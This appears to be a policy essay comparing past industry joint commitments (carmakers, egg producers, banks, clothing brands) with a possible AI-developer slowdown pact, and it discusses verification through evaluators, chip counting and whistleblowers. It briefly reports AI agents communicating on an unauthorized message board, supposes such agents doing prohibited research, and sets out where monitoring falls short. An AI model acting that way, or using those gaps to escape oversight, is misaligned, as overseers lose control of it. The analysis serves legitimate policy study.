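In 1953 the American carmakers agreed to research air pollution together, and from 1955 they shared their patents on pollution controls. They said this would let all of them benefit from any one company's progress. A Los Angeles pollution official, S. Smith Griswold, told a conference in 1964 that the arrangement had instead guaranteed "that no manufacturer would break ranks", according to The Pop History Dig, a history website.

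The Justice Department agreed with him and in January 1969 sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. Fifteen states brought their own case the next year. According to the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), the companies had agreed to install controls only on a uniform date and, at least three times, to try to delay them.

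One of these alleged delays concerned a cheap device that pipes unburned gases from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the cylinders. The carmakers already fitted it to new cars sold in California. Commercial Motor's *U.S. Anti-pollution Drive* reported that in December 1961 the board of their association agreed to fit it to every American car from the following autumn. This looked like a generous joint concession. Abraham Ribicoff, a member of President Kennedy's cabinet, had threatened to ask Congress for a law unless the device was on all 1964 models. Time's *Autos* said the industry had gone him "one better" by choosing the 1963 models.

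The states described the same decision as a conspiracy. They claimed that the companies could have installed the device nationally on their 1962 models, that at least some had been willing to, and that all had agreed to wait. Both accounts could be true, because a common date could have made the slowest companies act a year before the government's deadline while keeping the most prepared from acting a year before that.

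Outsiders ended a second alleged delay. California planned to require exhaust controls on new cars about a year after certifying two working devices. The carmakers maneuvered for more time, and Ford said it could not be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices, all made by companies outside the car industry. Two months later the carmakers said they would meet the requirement on their 1966 models. They met it mainly with engine adjustments that Chrysler had known about since 1957.

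Nobody proved the conspiracy in court. The companies denied it, and a grand jury sat for 18 months without returning an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The carmakers' lawyer said he knew of no other case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem. In October 1969 the court approved a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the settlement, bars them from agreeing "to delay installation" or restraining one another's decisions about installation dates, but still lets them do joint research.

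People who had breathed the smog got nothing from antitrust law. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of suits by 22 states and others because they wanted to repair environmental harm and antitrust law protects competition, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). By then carmakers no longer controlled the timing, because Congress had set deadlines for cleaner cars in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The subscribers suing AI developers have avoided the problem that defeated the smog suits because they are complaining as customers about a product they pay for.

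### Egg producers and the size of a cage

American egg producers acted under pressure from campaigners and large customers. In 2000 McDonald's told its suppliers to give each hen 72 square inches of cage, when around 50 was common. The producers' main cooperative, United Egg Producers, took advice from a committee of scientists and in 2002 started a certification program that raised the minimum space per hen in steps to 67 square inches by 2008. Certified companies had to follow the rules in all their henhouses, including those that supplied customers who hadn't asked for better treatment.

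A producer that acted alone in giving its hens more room would have had higher costs than its rivals. Producers that acted together could hope to avoid that disadvantage and also gain from higher prices. Going from 50 to 67 square inches per hen leaves room for about a quarter fewer hens in the same cages, so supply falls unless producers build more. People keep buying eggs when the price goes up, so a small cut in supply can raise the price a lot. If a 1 percent cut raised it by 5 percent, producers would take in about 4 percent more revenue from fewer eggs, and their customers would bear the whole cost of the concession.

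Buyers claimed that this had been the purpose all along, and juries disagreed. In 2018 a federal jury in Philadelphia found for the producers. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2020 and approved the trial judge's use of the rule of reason, because the cage program was not an express agreement to produce fewer eggs. In 2023 a jury in Illinois found that the cooperative, a related exporting group and two large producers, Cal-Maine and Rose Acre, had conspired to restrict supply. It awarded the food companies Kraft, General Mills, Kellogg and Nestlé $17.7 million in damages, which the law triples. The Illinois plaintiffs also pointed to exports that the producers had arranged at a loss, which are hard to explain as an animal welfare measure.

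The cooperative's certification program survived its lawsuits and did give hens more room, though 67 square inches per hen is still less than a sheet of letter paper. The larger change, the move away from cages, came from laws in California and other states and from promises by McDonald's and many other buyers to use only cage-free eggs. By 2024 about 40 percent of American laying hens lived outside cages.

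### The banks that left one after another

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the support of the United Nations, and later grew to more than 140. Its members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and each agreed to set its own targets for 2030. A bank that refuses to lend to an oil company loses the interest, and if a rival makes the loan, the oil gets pumped anyway. A joint promise might have prevented both outcomes if it had bound most of the large lenders.

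American officials attacked the alliance from the start. In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents about it from the six largest American banks. A House committee investigated what it called a "climate cartel". Texas also had a law that kept state business from firms it judged to be boycotting oil and gas companies, so a bank could lose money by being a member even if the courts found that the alliance complied with antitrust law.

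The Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapsed although no court had ruled it illegal. Goldman Sachs left on December 6, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo followed on December 20, Citigroup and Bank of America on December 31, Morgan Stanley on January 2, 2025, and JPMorgan Chase on January 7. Canada's largest banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks left in the spring.

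In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's rules, which had required targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS followed in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the members it needed to be useful. The remaining members voted to end it as a membership organization, and it closed in October.

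The departures look like an assurance game running backwards. Each bank had less reason to stay once others had gone, and the first to leave faced less criticism than it would have a few years earlier. The agreement did nothing to slow them down, because a bank could resign without penalty. Most said they would keep their own climate goals, but Wells Fargo abandoned its targets for financed emissions within about two months of leaving.

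The effect of the legal threat is hard to separate from self-interest here. Lending to oil and gas companies had become more attractive since 2021, and a bank that wanted to do more of it could give the legal threat as its reason for leaving. But European banks under much less American pressure stayed longer, which suggests that the threats did matter.

### Clothing brands in Bangladesh

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, H&M, Inditex, Primark and dozens of other brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

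Unions had proposed a similar agreement before the disaster. The American company PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed it in 2012 on condition that at least four companies took part. Only the German retailer Tchibo also signed. As in Knoxville, the participation threshold protected the willing firms from having to act alone, but it also kept the agreement from taking effect. The Rana Plaza disaster led other companies to join.

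The brands had good reason to act together. A factory often sews for several of them, so if one brand paid for fire doors, its competitors would also get their clothes from a safer factory without paying for it. A factory could also ignore one customer's demands more easily than demands from nearly all its European customers.

The Accord bound each brand in several ways:

- Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings.
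- Brands had to require repairs, help make sure that factories could afford them, and stop buying from any factory that refused.
- Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the program.
- Either side could take a dispute to arbitration, and courts in a brand's home country could enforce the result.

The unions used the last of these in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

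The program eventually covered more than 1,600 factories and about two million workers. Within seven years the factories had fixed over 90 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many repairs ran far behind schedule. Walmart and Gap had refused to sign because of the legal liability. They and other North American companies set up a less binding program, which ended in 2018. The biggest legal threat to the Accord came from Bangladesh's courts, not competition authorities. After a long dispute over the Accord's right to operate in Bangladesh, a new council that includes local manufacturers took over its work there in 2020. Brands and unions signed a successor agreement in 2021 and later extended it to Pakistan.

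### Binding promises and the law

| Agreement | Could anyone enforce it? | How the authorities responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch chicken | It never took effect | ACM objected | Supermarkets met the standard separately |
| Pollution controls | Apparently not in court | Justice Department sued, then settled | Outside inventors and new laws set the pace |
| Cage space | Auditors could withdraw certification | Courts let buyers' claims go to juries | Modest gain, later overtaken by cage-free rules |
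| Bank climate targets | No | State officials and Congress investigated | Collapsed in 2025 |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes, through arbitration | Bangladeshi courts restricted it | Most hazards repaired |

The Accord was the only one of the five agreements that let someone outside the industry force a company to keep its word, and it came closest to achieving what it promised. The binding terms probably helped, but the brands also faced blame for more than 1,100 deaths and could afford the repairs. A bank that stopped lending to oil companies would have lost a whole line of business, so an equally strict contract might have kept the banks from joining.

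Antitrust law threatened some joint concessions more than others. The Dutch supermarkets agreed to stop selling a product, the carmakers allegedly agreed to delay one, and the egg producers adopted rules that left room for fewer hens. The clothing brands' Accord did not limit how many shirts they could sell. An agreement among AI developers to test models more thoroughly is closer to the Accord, whereas an agreement to release them later is closer to the carmakers' alleged agreement on a common date.

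### When a joint standard becomes a ceiling

A joint standard can hold back firms that would have done more, and the risk depends partly on how the firms write it. The Dutch plan set a minimum, so Jumbo could go further, and it did, allowing 30 kilos of chicken per square meter when the plan allowed 38. A common date doesn't allow this, because it forbids a firm to be early. If the carmakers did agree to wait for one another, the slowest of them determined when everyone's cars would become cleaner.

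Several European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic, a French technology site. The same article quotes Roger Alford, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks AI developers could face a similar charge if they agreed *not* to adopt safety measures.

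Even a minimum can become the most that firms do in practice, because once they have all adopted it, they can tell customers and legislators that they have dealt with the problem. Ate Up With Motor's *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*, an enthusiast's history, calls the carmakers' voluntary crankcase device a "cynical effort to derail" California's exhaust standards. The effort failed, partly because the state kept testing what other companies could build.

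AI developers could make a ceiling less likely by agreeing to test each new model for *at least* 60 days, for example, which would leave a more cautious company free to take 120. They would also need someone with a reason to raise the minimum as models become more capable. In Bangladesh, the unions had such a reason because their members worked in the buildings, and they held half the seats on the committee.

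## Could an AI developer break such an agreement, and who would know?

Any diner could see whether a Southern merchant had kept his promise to desegregate, but an AI developer does much of its most important work where customers can't see it. It may use a model internally to help build the next one and never release it. If developers agreed to slow down, they would need another way to check whether their rivals were complying.

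### Four ways to break a promise

Suppose four developers agree that from March 1 none will carry out a training run above a stated size, and that each will wait 60 days before using a new model in its own AI research.

A developer could cheat in secret by splitting a large run into several that each look small enough, or by letting its researchers use the new model after 20 days. It might also break the agreement without knowing. Holland & Knight recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had authorized. Agents that can do that might also carry out research their developer had promised to postpone.

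A developer could instead leave openly, as the banks left their climate alliance and as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Or it could stay and reinterpret the terms. For example, the size of a training run depends on whether the developer counts failed attempts, text that other models generated for the run, and later rounds of reinforcement learning.

Finally, a developer could move the work to somebody the agreement doesn't cover. It might license a model that it paid a partner to train, or rent a data center through a subsidiary abroad.

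| What the developer does | What an outsider could see | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats in secret | A surprisingly good model months later, or a leak from staff | The training run, and any internal use of the model |
| Leaves openly | The announcement | Work it did before the announcement |
| Reinterprets the terms | The wording, and any public argument about it | The figures that would settle the argument |
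| Moves the work elsewhere | Company filings, chip purchases, a new license or partnership | Who really designed the model and who is using it |

### How AI companies kept earlier promises

Nobody has yet tested a joint promise to slow down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months, and Felstead notes that no lab did. But AI companies have made less demanding promises together, and researchers have checked whether the companies kept some of them.

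In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024.

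The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

The companies may have kept more of their promises than these scores suggest, because only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how. The scores also can't show whether the commitments led a company to do anything it wouldn't have done anyway. But they do show how little outsiders can learn without a system for monitoring compliance, which the White House did not set up. Wang and colleagues also found much of the wording too vague to determine what would count as keeping a promise.

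The White House also changed which models the promise covered. In July 2023 it applied only to models more powerful than any company had yet released, so a company well behind the leaders could make a big advance that the promise didn't cover. When more companies signed that September, the new wording covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. On paper this was already a joint commitment to stop, but each company set its own threshold.

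By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded those 12 that December on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The grades measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them. A company could technically keep its Seoul promise by publishing a weak framework and following it.

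In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. The dispute centered on Google's description of the March version as "experimental". Google maintained that it was honoring its commitments.

Publishing a document is far easier than delaying a model. If eight of 20 companies hadn't published one by the end of 2025, a promise to slow down would need much closer checking.

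### Evaluators inside the companies

More than 100 researchers and others answered the executives' September calls for embedded evaluators with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full control over what they wrote, to have no other significant business with the company, and to disclose what they had been able to see.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also could not show whether a developer had kept to a limit on training or a 60-day wait before internal use.

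Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit evaluators, on quite different terms. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table lists some of the terms, taken from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

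| Evaluator | Team or period | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | Material on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
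| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Results on released models only |

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

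Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for this work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

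This is a small example of what could happen to a pacing agreement. Altman's phrase had no agreed definition, so OpenAI could offer less and say it was making a start. Outsiders found out quickly because the evaluators had insisted on the right to describe their limits. So far, OpenAI has faced only criticism for this.

There is little public sign of embedded evaluators at Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, though the White House accord gives its signatories until the end of December to hire an external auditor. Kumari reported in November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much safety testing still took place inside the companies, including Google DeepMind.

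### What the evaluators would miss

None of these evaluators has the job of checking a company's pace, and even if they did, their existing terms would leave gaps. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a secret breach would be easiest with those models. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, and a better architecture is one way to get a more capable model from the same computing power.

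Investigators also have little time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Evaluators may also depend on the company they are checking. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' open letter rules out that kind of tie.

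Still, evaluators could verify a slowdown without making the underlying figures public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and rivals would need this information to verify a slowdown themselves. An evaluator with access to all four developers could look at the figures and tell them only whether each had stayed within the limit.

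### Counting chips

Governments have required developers to report large training runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ computing operations in training. President Biden's 2023 order required American companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A company that was secretly breaking an agreement would presumably not report the run, so someone has to be able to check for unreported runs.

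A very large training run needs so many chips that an inspector who knows how many a developer has, and how long they were running, can calculate the largest run it could have carried out. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips does 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and completes a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes almost ten months.

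Outsiders can estimate a data center's size from satellite images and its power supply, but they can't easily tell what it is computing. Chips training a forbidden model can look much like chips answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors could later compare these copies with the developer's account of its training. They would also need a register of who owns which chips, and would miss unregistered chips, such as smuggled ones or those in a country outside the agreement.

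Even perfect monitoring of chips would miss progress that needs little extra computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer that stayed under a fixed limit for 16 months could train a model as good as one that would have needed four times the limit at the start. A limit on computing would slow the developer but not stop it, and AI that helps with research might shorten that halving time.

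Amodei has suggested that developers could also limit how they structure training runs and their use of AI to improve AI. Inspectors couldn't check either limit by counting chips, so they would have to read the company's internal records. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would catch some of what a limit on computing misses, because a more efficient method also lowers perplexity. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since published data on its models' perplexity over time. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures.

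### Staff who report a breach

The engineers who carry out a breach are the most likely to notice it. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of them. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of that law.

An engineer who sees that a training run is 20 percent over a privately agreed limit may be unable to point to a broken law or a specific danger. If she told a rival, her employer could sue her for revealing trade secrets. A usable agreement would therefore have to name someone outside the company to receive such reports, and each developer would have to promise in advance not to punish the people who make them.

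The evaluators could play this part, but OpenAI's terms with Apollo make it difficult. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined.

Employees may also stay quiet because they own shares in the company, which could lose value if the company had to stop work. If only a dozen trusted people know about a breach, few people could report it.

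### Who could punish a developer?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank supervisor's agency can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can publish its findings and, if the company objects, argue in public or leave.

Each rival could respond to a breach by resuming its own work. It may lawfully do this for its own reasons, although writing the threat into the agreement would add to the evidence that an agreement exists. Joint punishment would be legally riskier. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had boycotted shops for selling copies of its members' designs. The Court objected to a private group making its own rules and punishing those who broke them, even though the designers said they were only stopping a wrong. Developers that jointly refused to sell computing power to one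 that broke the agreement could expect a similar ruling.

A body with legal authority would avoid this difficulty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis proposed the idea in an essay, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. That authority can fine or expel American stockbrokers, and its power comes from a law requiring most of them to belong. A developer expelled from a voluntary body could carry on without it.

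Governments can also act without any agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A prosecutor would have less evidence if a developer quietly exceeded a promised limit on model size and nothing went wrong. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to act against a developer that publicly and falsely claimed to have paused, but it would first have to discover that the claim was false.

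### When a lead outlasts the punishment

In the monthly ten-store example, a store that cheated gained 4 units a month until its rivals retaliated. Its result then fell to −8, compared with −2 if it had honored the deal, and it had no lasting advantage to make up for the loss.

An AI developer might have a reason to break an agreement to pause work. Suppose each month of secret work gives it a lead worth 1 unit a month after its rivals resume.

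| Rivals find out after | Gain from cheating so far | Monthly result once they resume | Compared with honoring the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | −5 | 3 worse |
| 6 months | 24 | −2 | The same |
| 12 months | 48 | +4 | 6 better |

If the rivals find out after three months, the cheat loses its gain within another four. If they take six months, it keeps the gain for good, and the threat that everyone will resume no longer deters it. The threat is weaker still if the cheat's lead keeps growing. If a cheat were caught after three months and its lead then grew by another unit every month, it would lose only 6 of its 12 units before it was doing as well as if it had kept the agreement, and after that it would do better.

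In Gan's model, a lab at full speed covers the second half of the work in only about three months. Inspections every three months would catch a lab that cheated early in the work, with plenty of time to respond. But if the labs had agreed to stop at the halfway point, a lab that broke the agreement just after an inspection could finish by the next one. Labs would therefore be most tempted to break the agreement first at that stage, when it would matter most.

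The threat to resume is at least easier to believe than the stores' threat to resegregate, because a developer whose rival is racing ahead has a strong reason to race too. But carrying out the threat, even in response to a false alarm, would restore the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Developers could reduce that risk by responding in proportion to the violation. For example, if one exceeded the limit by two weeks' work, it could stop for four weeks while the others waited.

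A better punishment would take away the lead. Everalbum, a photo app company, misled users about how it used their photos, and in 2021 the FTC made it delete the algorithms it had built with those photos. A law could similarly make a developer delete a model it had trained in breach of a limit. This would remove most of the reward no matter how late the breach was found, unless the developer had already used the model to make discoveries that its staff would remember.

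### What pressure would an AI holdout face?

Southern protesters could make holding out the worse choice for merchants by picketing the last segregated stores. But an AI developer that held out would gain its rivals' customers and might not face more pressure.

Protesters could gather outside one office instead of five, but they have no equivalent way to keep customers away, as protesters did at Southern lunch counters. Many of a developer's customers are businesses that want the best model at the lowest price, and they may not notice which developers have signed an agreement. California's lawsuit was against OpenAI, which had endorsed a slower pace, and not Meta, which had rejected a coordinated slowdown. This suggests that official pressure follows incidents rather than refusals to cooperate.

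Staff might have more influence, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. Employees of Meta were among those who signed the July statement asking for the means to slow down. But those who feel strongly might move to a developer inside the agreement, and the holdout would then have fewer people to object.

Legal liability could increase as more companies join. American courts deciding whether a company was careless often consider what others in its industry do. If four developers test every new model for 60 days and a fifth releases one after a week that then causes serious harm, the victims' lawyer would point to the other four. Zuckerberg cites liability as a reason developers are already careful. The argument would be harder to make about pace alone, because the victims would have to show that moving more slowly would have prevented the harm.

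All of this would put little pressure on a Chinese developer with few American customers. American chip controls restrict it whether or not it joins, so it gains nothing by cooperating unless the US government offers to relax them. The government could put more pressure on a domestic holdout by buying AI only from developers that accept inspection. A company can lose a federal contract on a definite date, much as a store could lose its Easter trade.
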